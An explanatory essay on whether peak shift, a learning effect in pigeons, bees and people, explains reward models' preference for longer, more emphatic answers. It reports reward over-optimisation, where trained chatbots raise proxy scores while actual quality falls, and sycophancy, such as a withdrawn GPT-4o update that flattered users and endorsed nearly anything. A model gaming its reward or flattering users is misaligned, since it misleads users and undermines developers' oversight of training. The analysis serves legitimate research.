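# Does peak shift explain why reward models favour longer and more emphatic answers?

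## Reward models and the preference for exaggerated answers

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number meant to track how much people would like the answer. Chatbot developers train it on human choices between pairs of answers. They then use its scores in place of human judgement to train the chatbot, because asking people at every step would cost too much. Some reward models score long, confident, flattering or heavily formatted answers higher than people would, and chatbots trained on those scores can learn to produce such answers.

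Psychologists have found a similar pattern, called peak shift, in experiments on learning. A learner trained to tell two stimuli apart tends to respond most to an exaggerated version of the rewarded one. The comparison with reward models is natural because they also learn by contrast, from pairs of chosen and rejected answers. It is less clear whether peak shift explains their behaviour, since there are more ordinary explanations in the labels and the data.

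### From choices to scores

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt, with one labelled chosen and the other rejected. A well-documented early case is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each of the roughly 33,000 prompts yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. The team thought that was high for such an open-ended task, but it still leaves a good deal of noise in the labels, apart from any bias they may contain.

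Developers have since added other ways to collect preferences. Some annotators mark on an eight-point scale how much better one answer is, some users click a thumb up or down, and in mathematics a program can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. Most developers still reduce the result to chosen and rejected, according to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Lambert adds that "chosen" means only better than the alternative, so both answers may be good, or both wrong. He also notes that developers try to collect pairs from recent versions of the model they are training. The pairs therefore cover only the lengths, tones and layouts that those models produce. The training range of a feature such as length is the span of values it takes in those pairs.

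To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. They fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952 that turns comparisons into scores. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x. The rule is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

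and the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,\text{chosen}) - r(x,\text{rejected})\big).$$

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. For this difference of 1.5, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a probability of 0.82 that people will prefer A. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.20, and training widens the gap a little. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.70, and training pushes about four and a half times as hard to narrow the gap. When three out of four annotators prefer A, the average loss is smallest at a difference of about 1.10, where the formula gives 0.75. In *Lecture 2* of his course on the subject, Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry model a useful approximation and not a law of nature.

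The prediction and the loss depend only on the difference between the two scores, so they would be the same if A had scored 102.0 and B 100.5. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that comparisons determine the scores only up to a constant, which may differ from prompt to prompt. Ouyang and colleagues used this freedom to shift their scores so that answers written by their own contractors averaged zero. A correlation between length and score across different prompts could come partly from these constants, which training does not determine. When studying length or flattery, it is therefore sounder to compare answers to the same prompt.

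### How scores shape the answers people see

The simplest use of a reward model is to generate several answers, score them all and show the user the best, a method called best-of-N sampling. In rejection sampling, developers do the same with perhaps 10 to 30 answers per prompt and then train the chatbot to imitate the winners. The more elaborate method is reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot (called the policy in this setting) adjusts its own behaviour to earn higher scores, while a penalty holds it near its starting point. Lamparth and colleagues give the standard result for where such training ends up if it fully succeeds:

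$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here π_ref is the policy before training, π* is the policy after it, and β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.5, a score advantage of 1.5 multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e³, or about 20. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change these odds. Doubling every score raises the multiplier from 20 to about 400, even though the ranking of answers stays the same. The number of points a reward model adds for an extra paragraph or a compliment therefore affects how strongly training favours answers that contain one.

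Hard training on a reward model's score tends to keep raising that score after the answers have stopped improving. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, describes a 2023 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Consulting people throughout was too expensive, so a large reward model stood in for human judges and labelled the pairs. Smaller reward models learned from those labels, and a policy was then trained against the smaller models. Their scores kept climbing, while the large model's score for the same answers rose and then fell. The large model both labelled the pairs and served as the standard of quality, so the gap cannot come from human annotators whose tastes differed from that standard. The experiment does not show that length or confidence produced the gap, though Lambert lists verbose, confident-sounding answers among the usual symptoms of this failure.

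The best-known failure outside the laboratory was an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on April 25, 2025, and withdrew it three days later because it flattered users and endorsed nearly anything they told it. According to Lambert's summary of the company's account, one cause was a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which outweighed the other signals during training.

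### Four features and three claims

If someone asks whether to keep tomatoes in the fridge, a plain answer might read, "Usually not until they are ripe. Cold slows ripening and can dull the flavour." An exaggerated answer might read, "What a brilliant question, and how right you are to care about flavour! **Never refrigerate an unripe tomato.** There is no doubt whatsoever about this. • **Ripening:** cold stops it. • **Flavour:** cold destroys it. • **Verdict:** keep unripe tomatoes out of the fridge, because cold stops ripening and destroys flavour." The second answer is longer, more flattering, more heavily formatted and more certain than the facts allow, but it gives the reader no more useful information.

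If a reward model scored the second answer higher, the score alone would not show which of the four features raised it. Human labels have the same limitation. In a teaching example from Lambert's *Lecture 8*, an annotator compares the answer "Paris" with a version that adds a date and the Eiffel Tower, and picks the longer one. The label does not record whether the annotator chose it for the extra facts or the extra words. Researchers therefore build counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of an answer that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one feature.

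Penalising one kind of exaggeration can also encourage another when a policy is trained to maximise the reward score. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model against a leading open reward model and subtracted points for length. The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but it also made them overconfident and reduced accuracy on trivia questions. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed.

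Discussions of all this often run together three claims that need different evidence.

In the mildest form of this preference, longer or more formatted answers tend to score higher than other answers to the same prompt. This may not be a fault, because people may prefer them too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's preference separately from its disagreement with people. The skew rate is the share of counterfactual pairs in which a model favours the version with more of a feature, such as length. The miscalibration rate is the share in which the model's choice differs from that of the majority of three human judges. The models tested favoured the version with a list 89.5 percent of the time, but the reward models among them disagreed with people on only about 15 percent of such pairs, because people mostly liked the lists too.

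A stronger claim is that a reward model scores the exaggerated version higher where people prefer the plain one, and Bharadwaj and colleagues found this too. Across the five features they studied (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness), having more of the feature correlated slightly negatively with human preference on the counterfactual pairs (−0.12 on average) and clearly positively with a strong reward model's preference (+0.36). Researchers can also look for such conflicts in real votes. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test set taken from a public collection of human preferences between chatbot answers. In each pair, one answer is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and has at least as much formatting, but the person chose the shorter one. If a reward model does badly on this set, its scores conflict with people's choices about ordinary chatbot replies, since the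 selection rule doesn't require either reply to be unusual.

The remaining claim is that the score keeps rising beyond the training range. If the answers in a reward model's training pairs run from 50 to 600 words, its score for a 2,000-word answer depends on how it extrapolates from shorter ones, because annotators judged none that long. Neither of the other claims involves extrapolation.

A reward model's scores may rise with length on average, conflict with human judgement, or keep rising beyond the training range, and each of these claims needs its own evidence. A score that climbs until 300 words and then levels off rises with length on average over the training range, but not beyond it. A reward model that scores a 300-word answer above a 150-word one, against the wishes of the people asked, has erred well within that range, and may even have faithfully copied the labels of other people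 with different tastes. A score that keeps rising past 600 words doesn't have to conflict with human judgement, since people might welcome the longer answer for some prompts. Even the mildest claim, that scores rise with length on average, fails for some models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that several recent reward models penalise long answers. Peak shift concerns responses to stimuli more extreme than the rewarded one, so testing it requires evidence about scores beyond the training range, which most of the familiar complaints about wordy or flattering chatbots don't provide.

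### Three explanations

If peak shift is the cause, learning to tell chosen answers from rejected ones is enough to give the highest score to an answer that is further from the rejected answers than the chosen ones are. If the cause is annotator bias, the people who label the pairs favour a feature that the designers did not want rewarded, and the reward model learns that preference. If the cause is a spurious correlation, the feature is more common in preferred answers but is not why people prefer them, and the reward model still relies on it. More than one of these explanations could be true of the same model, and the explanation for length could differ from the one for flattery.

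The choice between these explanations matters to people who argue that trained systems come to want distorted proxies of whatever their training rewarded. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and an online supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, illustrates it with taste and flattery. They write that it was easier for natural selection to attach pleasure to the taste of sugar than to give our ancestors a concept of nutrition. That worked while tasty food was nourishing, but people can now make food that tastes better than its nutritional value warrants. On their account, chatbots similarly acquired an impulse to flatter, because training often reinforced flattery and because the data fit "do what helps the person" no better than "do what makes the person say it helped". In a companion piece, *AI-Induced Psychosis*, they point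 to flattery that survived OpenAI's attempts to remove it and conclude that "you don't get what you train for". How far flattery supports that conclusion depends on its cause. If annotators rewarded it, the developers got roughly what they trained for, though not what they wanted. Peak shift would suit the argument better in one respect, since a system could then overshoot even when every label was sound, but the overshoot would have a predictable direction, which fits poorly with their emphasis on unpredictability. Yudkowsky and Soares do not invoke peak shift in either piece, and their point about ambiguous data is closer to annotator bias and spurious correlation. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, disputes a later step in the argument. He thinks an AI's motives can be strange and still safe, provided they lead it to refuse dangerous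 options in practice.

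## Peak shift in animals and people

Psychologists usually trace peak shift to an experiment on pigeons that Harley Hanson published in 1959. Hanson gave the birds food for pecking a small disc lit by yellowish-green light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres, the S+ or rewarded stimulus. For four groups he then added an S−, or unrewarded stimulus, by sometimes changing the light to a longer wavelength at which pecking earned nothing. The S− was 555, 560, 570 or 590 nanometres, depending on the group. A control group never had an S−. Hanson then stopped the food, showed every bird wavelengths on both sides of 550 and counted its pecks at each. These counts, plotted against wavelength, form a generalization gradient, a curve of response strength across stimuli that differ from the trained one along a dimension.

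The control birds pecked most at 550 nanometres. Birds that had learned to ignore a nearby S− pecked most at about 540, a colour that had never earned them food. Ghirlanda and Enquist's *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* compares the four groups and finds that the closer the S− was to 550, the further the peak shifted away from the S−. Pecking declined again at still shorter wavelengths, so the birds had not simply learned to prefer shorter wavelengths.

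The birds trained with an S− also pecked much faster at their peaks than the control birds did at theirs, and they hardly pecked at the S−.

### Spence's explanation

Kenneth Spence had published an explanation in 1937, more than twenty years before Hanson's result. He wanted to know why an animal that has learned to choose the larger of two squares will often choose a still larger one if offered it. He showed that the animal could do this without grasping the relation "larger".

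On his account, each reward at the S+ builds up a tendency to respond, called excitation. Excitation is strongest at the S+ and weakens as stimuli become less similar to it. Each unrewarded response at the S− builds up inhibition, which spreads in the same way around the S−. The animal's response to any stimulus is the excitation at that stimulus minus the inhibition. The excitatory curve is almost flat near its top, so a small step from the S+ away from the S− lowers excitation only slightly but lowers inhibition a good deal. The difference is therefore greatest somewhat beyond the S+, and it shrinks further out, where there is little excitation left.

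An example with invented numbers for Hanson's colours illustrates the subtraction. It assumes that both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, and that training at 560 nanometres continues until the bird stops pecking at that colour.

| Wavelength (nm) | Excitation | Inhibition | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 | 41 | 11 | 30 |
| 540 | 80 | 33 | 47 |
| 550 (S+) | 100 | 64 | 36 |
| 560 (S−) | 80 | 80 | 0 |

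The bird responds most strongly to 540 nanometres, although excitation is strongest at 550. If the S− is moved out to 570, excitation there is only 41, so 41 points of inhibition are enough to stop the pecking. Only about 17 of them reach 550 nanometres and 6 reach 540. The response is then 83 at 550 and 74 at 540, so the peak is back close to the S+. A nearby S− shifts the peak further because the bird needs more inhibition to stop responding to it, and more of that inhibition spreads to the S+.

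The subtraction correctly predicts the position of the peak but not its height. Inhibition can only lower a response, so Hanson's birds should have pecked less at their peaks than the control birds did at theirs, but they pecked more. Simply adding gradients also fails in a case Ghirlanda and Enquist cite, in which pigeons were rewarded at two wavelengths only 10 nanometres apart. The pigeons pecked only slightly more between the two wavelengths, where adding the excitatory curves predicts a much larger increase.

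Later theories of learning keep Spence's idea but do not assume the two curves in advance. *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* (Lee and Livesey, 2018) describes the common version. Each colour activates many small elements, and neighbouring colours share most of them. An element that both the S+ and the S− activate gains strength on rewarded trials and loses it on unrewarded ones, so it ends up weak. Elements gain the most strength when the S+ activates them much more than the S− does, and a colour slightly beyond the S+ activates more of these than the S+ itself. Any learner, not only a pigeon, could produce the shift if it adjusts weights on overlapping features, raising them for one stimulus and lowering them for the other.

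### When the shift appears and when it doesn't

Without an S−, the peak on a dimension such as colour or position stays at the rewarded value. In *Spatial peak shift and generalization in pigeons*, Cheng, Spetch and Johnston rewarded pigeons when a square appeared at one position on a screen. The gradient across positions was roughly bell-shaped and peaked at the rewarded position.

For the peak to shift along a dimension, the S− must also differ from the S+ along that dimension. Ghirlanda and Enquist discuss a 1960 experiment in which pigeons got food when a 1,000-hertz tone sounded and none in silence. Silence was the S−, but the birds still responded most at 1,000 hertz. Silence is no more like a low tone than a high one, so it cannot shift the peak in either direction.

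Strang and Muth (2023), in *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, trained bumblebees on artificial flowers that held sugar water in one colour (the S+) and plain water in another (the S−). They then tested the bees on 24 unrewarded flowers in six colours. The bees visited the colour one step from the S+, on the side away from the S−, about as often as the S+ itself. This is a weak shift, since a stronger one would have led them to visit the new colour more often than the S+. In a second experiment, bees trained on the S+ alone, without an S−, showed no shift.

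Rats, like Hanson's pigeons, show a larger peak shift when the two training stimuli are closer together. Weinberg (1973) found this by rewarding rats while they heard 14 clicks a second and then adding an unrewarded stimulus of 18, 36 or 72 clicks a second, or no sound. Roelofs, Boleij and colleagues (2016), in *Making Decisions under Ambiguity*, a review of tests for mood in animals, likewise expect peak shift mainly when the training stimuli are similar. They warn that it can be mistaken for optimism or pessimism when an animal responds to an unfamiliar cue.

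Peak shift seems to occur whether or not the animal has to do anything for its reward. Weiss (1992), in *Generalization peak shift for autoshaped and operant key pecks*, compared pigeons that had to peck for food with pigeons that got food after a light whether they pecked or not. Both kinds of training produced a peak shift.

An S− on each side of the S+ should cancel the shift, because the two push the peak in opposite directions. Alcalá, Lee and Urcelay (2026) tested this arrangement with people in *When time matters*. Participants watched coloured rectangles on a picture of a machine and learned that an aqua one usually came before a flash of lightning, while a slightly greener one and a slightly bluer one never did. They then rated how likely lightning was after each of 15 colours from green to blue. The average rating was highest at the aqua S+ in all three groups, which differed only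 in the timing of the colours and the lightning. No group had a single S−, so the experiment doesn't show how far the peak would have moved with only one. For answer length, the equivalent would be preference pairs in which some rejected answers are too long and others too short.

The least settled condition is whether peak shift requires mistakes during training. Terrace (1963), in *Discrimination learning with and without "errors"*, taught pigeons a colour discrimination with almost no pecks at the S−. He introduced the S− early in training, when it was brief and dim, then made it longer and brighter until it differed from the S+ only in colour. Terrace later reported that birds trained this way showed no peak shift, and he came to see the shift as a by-product of the birds' emotional reaction to unrewarded responses. If that fully explained the shift, the comparison with reward models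 would fail, because a reward model has no such reaction.

There are reasons to doubt it. When other researchers kept rewarding some pecks during the test, most birds with errorless training responded least at the S− and more on either side of it, so they had acquired inhibition. Terrace's birds had pecked so little near the S− that a dip could not show. *Developmental Designs and Adult Functions of Cortical Maps in Multiple Modalities*, a theoretical paper on the brain, also describes peak shift as following errorless training. Ghirlanda and Enquist point to Donald Blough's 1975 mathematical model of learning, which contains no emotions but produces realistic gradients with a peak shift.

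Peak shift has a mirror image around the S−, where the weakest response goes to a stimulus beyond it. Experimenters seldom see this because animals barely respond in that region. In a 1965 experiment, Norman Guttman first rewarded pigeons at 19 wavelengths between 510 and 600 nanometres, which raised their pecking across the whole range. He then trained them to tell 550 from 560. The extra pecking made the shifted low point visible. A reward model's scores have no floor at zero, so this shift would be easier to find there.

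### More of the same, or something different

Wavelength and pitch are dimensions along which a stimulus changes in kind, while loudness and brightness are intensity dimensions, along which it gets stronger or weaker. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) reviewed experiments on insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, including people, in *A century of generalization* and found that the two kinds of dimension give response gradients of different shapes. When a change redistributes a constant amount of stimulation among the sense organs, as a change of wavelength roughly does, the response peaks close to a familiar stimulus and is not much stronger there than at the familiar stimulus. When a change adds or removes stimulation, the gradient is often monotonic, meaning that the response keeps rising in one direction, so some new stimuli draw considerably stronger responses than any the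 animal has met.

A 1975 experiment with rats found the monotonic pattern, in which responding rises from the S− to the S+ and keeps rising beyond it. One group had to respond to noise at 87 decibels and ignore it at 78, and another group had the opposite task. Rats rewarded for responding to the louder noise responded even more to noises above 87 decibels, and rats rewarded for responding to the quieter one responded even more to noises below 78. The direction of the increase depended on the training, so a more intense stimulus does not always produce a stronger response.

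In *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, Ghirlanda and Enquist derive both shapes from one simple rule. They represent a stimulus as a list of numbers, one for the activity of each receptor in the sense organ. To find the overlap of two stimuli, they multiply the two activities of each receptor and add up the products. The strength of the response to a stimulus *s* then follows the index

$$d(s) = s \cdot s^{+} - s \cdot s^{-}$$

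which is its overlap with the S+ minus its overlap with the S−. Take a sense organ with two receptors, one that responds to loudness and one that picks up the unchanging background at 0.5. Let the loudness receptor's activity be 0.4 for the S− and 0.6 for the S+. The index is 0.08 at the S− and 0.12 at the S+. For a louder noise that takes the receptor to 0.8, it is 0.16. Each equal step in activity adds the same amount, and nothing in the formula ever turns the line downwards. Any score that is a weighted sum of features has the same property.

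Wavelength works differently because each colour receptor responds most to one wavelength and less to those on either side of it. When the light is far enough from the S+, the receptors that the S+ activated stop responding, so the overlap shrinks and the gradient falls again. The same formula therefore gives a peak, which shifts further when the S− is closer to the S+, as in Hanson's experiment.

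By the same formula, an animal trained on the S+ alone, with no S− in the usual sense, could respond more to a louder noise than to the S+ itself. In the two-receptor example, the S+ has an overlap of 0.61 with itself but 0.73 with the louder noise. A stronger response to more intense stimuli therefore does not prove that learning by contrast produced it. A better test is whether the direction of the shift reverses when the S+ and the S− change places, as it did in the rats.

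*Intensity generalisation*, a modelling paper, adds that these results are hard to reconcile with the intuitive idea that animals respond to a new stimulus according to how similar it is to a familiar one. If they did, no other stimulus should draw a stronger response than the S+, because nothing is more similar to the S+ than the S+ itself.

The rise may not go on forever. Six pigeons tested over a wide enough range of light intensities all showed peaked gradients, much like those for colour. A monotonic gradient may sometimes appear only because the experimenter stopped before reaching the peak. The evidence therefore supports little more than "often monotonic", and interpreting a gradient requires knowing the range tested.

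The review also covers supernormal stimuli, which are exaggerated stimuli that draw a stronger response than natural ones. Biologists have mostly studied them in the wild. When offered two grey dummy eggs, herring gulls usually preferred the lighter one, but they did not reliably prefer a white dummy. Male grayling butterflies chased dark paper females more than pale ones. Ringed plovers preferred dummy eggs with black speckles on white to their own eggs, which are dark brown on light brown. These preferences seem inborn, whereas peak shift comes from training, but Ghirlanda and Enquist conclude that the two do not differ in principle. In both, the reaction to a new stimulus depends on past experience with stimuli to respond to and stimuli to ignore, whether that experience was the individual's or its ancestors'.

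The claim is easier to defend in the laboratory, where the experimenter chooses the S−. For the plovers, Ghirlanda and Enquist suppose that the S− is the sand or gravel around the nest, so an egg with more contrast differs more from it. They call this conclusion provisional because the original researchers tried only one kind of dummy.

### Rules in people

People often show no peak shift after the kind of training that produces one in pigeons. Their accuracy keeps rising to the far end of the dimension, probably because they find a relational rule, such as "the greener one" or "category 1 is darker". Spence thought animals did not need this kind of knowledge. Such a rule is easiest to apply to extreme stimuli, because they clearly fall on one side.

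In *Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension* (2009), Livesey and McLaren trained people to sort two very similar shades of green and then had them judge a wider range of shades. The gradient had a shifted peak at first but became monotonic as the test went on. In the second experiment, only people who had not noticed during training how the two shades differed showed this change. Those who had noticed gave monotonic gradients from the start. Apparently the extreme shades in the test made the rule obvious to people who had missed it.

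Lee and Livesey then tested what people do when a rule they have learned stops applying on some trials. Each stimulus was a group of nine coloured circles. In training, one category had bluer and larger circles, and the other had greener and smaller ones. The researchers told each participant to attend to colour or to size. For one group, a rule about that feature applied on every test trial. For the other, it applied on only half of the trials, because on the rest the circles had an intermediate value of the feature. The first group showed a monotonic gradient and the second a peak shift. Within the second group, the pattern depended on whether the rule had applied on the previous trial. People seem to learn both what the stimuli look like and how they relate to each other, and to rely on appearance when the relation doesn't help.

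A shifted peak in a group's average may also come from mixing two kinds of people. Suppose half of a group responds by similarity, with ratings of 100 at the S+ and 80, 40 and 10 at the next three colours away from the S−, while the other half follows a rule and rates the same colours 50, 80, 90 and 100. The averages are 75, 80, 65 and 55, so the group's peak lies one step beyond the S+, although nobody peaks there. *Peak shift and rules in human generalization* (2018) tested this in two experiments on hue, one about causes and one about fear of a coming shock. The rules that people reported closely matched the shapes of their gradients. Group averages are therefore poor evidence of peak shift unless the individual curves show it too.

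A relational rule and a peak shift can both favour an exaggerated stimulus just beyond the S+. Further out, the response should hold or rise if the learner is using a rule, and fall if the learner is relying on similarity. Lee and Livesey point out that even this comparison can mislead, because a very broad similarity gradient may peak near or beyond the last stimulus in the test, so they also asked people how typical of the training each stimulus was. Someone who confidently classifies an extreme stimulus but rates it untypical is probably using a rule.

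### The safer bet

Another account explains peak shift by what the animal stands to gain. In 2005, Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj applied signal detection theory, a branch of statistics about choosing well when a signal is uncertain. A bee cannot perceive a flower's colour perfectly, and flowers of one species vary, so a flower that looks like the average rewarding one may belong to a similar species that offers nothing. A flower whose colour is less like the unrewarding species carries less risk of a mistake, so preferring it makes sense even if the bee has never seen that colour.

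Suppose that rewarding and unrewarding flowers are equally common, that their average colours are 10 units apart, and that each kind's colours, as the bee perceives them, follow a bell curve around their average with a standard deviation of 10 units. A flower whose colour matches the rewarding average has a 62 percent chance of being rewarding. The chance rises to 82 percent for a flower 10 units further from the unrewarding average, and to 92 percent for one 20 units further. If visiting the wrong flower is worse for the bee, or if unrewarding flowers are more common, the bee has more reason to prefer the exaggerated colour.

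Lynn and colleagues tested the signal-detection account on bumblebees, using artificial flowers whose numbers, range of colours and rewards they could change. The bees shifted their visits to new colours that reduced the risk of confusing good flowers with bad ones. This account is compatible with Spence's gradients, which describe how an animal might come to prefer the exaggerated stimulus, while signal detection describes why the preference would benefit the animal. But signal detection also predicts that the size of the shift depends on how harmful errors are and on the proportions of good and bad flowers, as well as on how far apart their colours are.

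The percentages in the example keep rising towards 100 because the calculation allows only two kinds of flower. A bee that meets a very strange colour could also consider that the thing is neither kind of flower. A learner without that third option has no reason to become more cautious as stimuli grow more extreme.

### Exaggeration in small neural networks

In 1993 Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak asked whether such preferences might arise in almost any system that learns to recognise things. They built small artificial neural networks, showed them simple pictures of birds, and used simulated evolution to select networks that responded to males of the right species and ignored other images. The selected networks responded more strongly to some exaggerated images, such as males with longer tails, than to the males they had evolved to recognise. Enquist and Arak proposed that real females might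 acquire similar biases as a side effect of recognising mates, and that males would then evolve to exploit them. On this view, a long tail need not be a sign of good health or good genes.

Marian Stamp Dawkins and Tim Guilford objected in 1995 that the preference might reflect the design of these very simple networks, and so might be weak evidence about real nervous systems. The objection has some force, because an animal has to recognise food, predators and rivals as well as mates, and will have met many odd objects it should ignore. A small network with one task has far less experience that could lower its response to an extremely long tail.

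Later modelling partly supports both sides. Ghirlanda and Enquist report that simple networks with realistic sensory input reproduce the gradients found in animals, so the effect does not depend on one network design. *Intensity generalisation* found that several simple models could account for gradients on both kinds of dimension, but only when their inputs resembled those from sense organs. Models with more abstract inputs failed on intensity. Whether a system's response peaks or keeps rising therefore depends a good deal on how the system represents the stimulus.

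The objection is weaker for reward models because they are artificial neural networks, so a quirk of such networks would still be relevant. But reward models are far larger than the networks Enquist and Arak built, and they start from language models already trained on a very wide range of text. Their internal representation of a long answer may be nothing like a receptor's response to a loud noise.

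## How a reward model scores answers beyond its training range

Suppose a reward model can measure only an answer's length and has learned from one preference pair, in which an annotator chose a 200-word answer over a 150-word one. To fit the pair, the model has to score the 200-word answer higher. The pair doesn't determine how the model scores answers longer than 200 words. Scores could keep rising with length, or peak at 210 words and then fall, and either pattern would fit the pair.

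Lamparth and colleagues note that many reward functions explain the same preferences, however large the sample, so more data helps only to a limited extent. Outside the training range, the score depends mostly on how the learner extrapolates. Two kinds of learner are simple enough to analyse on paper, and they extrapolate very differently from the same preference for a 200-word answer over a 150-word one.

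### Scoring by similarity

One kind of learner scores a new answer by its resemblance to answers it has already seen. It needs a kernel, a function that takes two inputs and returns a number for how alike they are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-y)^2}{2w^2}\right),$$

where the width w sets how quickly similarity fades. With a width of 50 words, two answers that differ by 50 words have a similarity of 0.61, and two that differ by 200 words have almost none.

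Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty on the score function itself:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(200) - r(150)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert r \rVert^2$$

The penalty, whose strength is λ, grows when r takes large values or changes sharply. Since the first term depends only on the difference between the two scores, *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) can treat preference learning as ordinary classification, with a kernel that compares pairs. Any part of r that leaves the difference unchanged adds to the penalty without reducing the loss, so training removes it. What remains is

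$$r(x) = \frac{1-p}{\lambda}\,\big[\,k(x,200) - k(x,150)\,\big],$$

where p is the probability that the trained model gives to the annotator's actual choice.

The bracket subtracts a hump of inhibition around the rejected answer from a hump of excitation around the chosen one, as in Spence's theory. Spence had to assume the two humps, but here they follow from the loss and the penalty. The score is highest near 227 words, 27 words longer than the chosen answer. The peak moves to about 238 words if the rejected answer has 175 words, and to about 210 if it has 100. The shift is larger when the rejected answer is closer in length to the chosen one, which matches the pattern Hanson found in pigeons.

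The peak stays within one kernel width of the chosen answer, however close the rejected answer is, so in this example it never passes 250 words. Further out, the score returns to zero, which is exactly halfway between the scores of the two training answers. If λ is set so that the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 80 percent, a 227-word answer has a 57 percent chance of beating the 200-word one. A 400-word answer has only a 33 percent chance against the 200-word answer, but a 67 percent chance against the 150-word one. It is so unlike either training answer that its score is close to zero, which is still higher than the rejected answer's score. The curve also has a low point near 123 words, which mirrors the peak.

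The weakness of this derivation is that the peak depends on the width. Doubling the width to 100 words moves the peak from 227 words to about 276, and nobody knows what the equivalent width would be in a large reward model, or whether there is a single one. Because the width can be chosen after the fact, the explanation can fit a wide range of overshoots, though it can't easily fit a score that keeps rising as answers get longer.

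With many pairs, the score is a weighted sum of one such term per pair. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) also uses this general form. Under the penalty above, each pair's weight is (1 − p)/λ, so pairs that the model still gets wrong count for more.

### Scoring by likelihood

A different learner has unlimited data and draws the best possible inference from it. Let the chosen answers come from one source and the rejected answers from another, so that each pair consists of an independent draw from each. In this case, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, the best Bradley–Terry score is

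$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_{+}(y \mid x)}{p_{-}(y \mid x)},$$

where p₊ and p₋ say how common answer y to prompt x is among the chosen and the rejected answers.

If two answers, A and B, are unlabelled, either A came from the chosen source and B from the rejected one, or the reverse. The odds of the first case against the second are p₊(A)p₋(B) to p₊(B)p₋(A), and the logarithm of those odds is r(A) − r(B), as the Bradley–Terry model requires.

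Now suppose that the lengths of chosen and rejected answers both follow bell curves, with averages of 200 and 150 words respectively and a standard deviation of 50 words each. The squared terms in the two curves cancel, leaving a score of r = 0.02 × length − 3.5, which rises by 0.02 with every extra word, without limit. A 400-word answer scores 4 points more than a 200-word one, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a 98 percent chance of winning.

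This exaggeration is correct, but only if the bell curves hold in the tails. In that case, a 400-word answer is about 90 times as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones, while a 200-word answer is only 1.6 times as common, so the longer answer is more likely to be a chosen one. The signal-detection account explains bees' preference for exaggerated flower colours in the same way. The data can hardly confirm the shape of the tails, though, because only about one chosen answer in 30,000 would be longer than 400 words.

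Small changes in the assumed spread make a large difference there. If the standard deviation of the rejected answers is 60 words instead of 50, the score peaks near 314 words and then falls, because very long answers are relatively more common among the rejected ones. If it is 40, the score rises faster and faster. The table gives the chance that an answer of each length beats a 200-word answer, according to the similarity learner (with the 80 percent setting) and two versions of the likelihood learner.

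| Length of answer | Similarity, width 50 | Likelihood, equal spreads | Likelihood, rejected spread 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 words | 20% | 27% | 30% |
| 250 words | 53% | 73% | 63% |
| 300 words | 38% | 88% | 69% |
| 400 words | 33% | 98% | 58% |
| 600 words | 33% | over 99% | 1% |

In all three columns, 200 words beats 150 and 250 beats 200. The columns start to differ at 300 words and differ completely by 600. The theorem from Pukdee and colleagues does not apply at that length, because its guarantee that Bradley–Terry training recovers the right preferences covers only pairs of answers compared in the data.

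The differences matter because training a policy on the scores moves its answers towards the lengths where the curves diverge. Suppose the policy starts with answers averaging 200 words, with a standard deviation of 50, and that training fully succeeds with the penalty strength β at 0.5. The average answer grows to 300 words under the rising line and 243 under the curve that peaks at 314. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.1, the averages are 700 and 286. Weakening the penalty further would keep lengthening the answers under the line, but under the curve their average would not exceed 314 words.

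### What neural networks do past the edge of the data

In *Artificial neural networks as models of stimulus control*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (1998) trained small neural networks on the same tasks given to animals and confirmed that the networks can show peak shift. How a real reward model behaves far from its training data is a separate question, and research on how neural networks extrapolate supports more than one answer.

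In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied plain feedforward networks built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Such a network computes a function made of straight pieces, so its predictions must eventually follow a straight line as they move away from the training data. This happened surprisingly soon in networks trained on curved functions. Straight lines fitted their predictions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.99, nearly as soon as the data ended. For two-layer networks of unlimited width, Xu and colleagues also proved that the slope approaches a constant, with the remaining error shrinking in inverse proportion to the distance.

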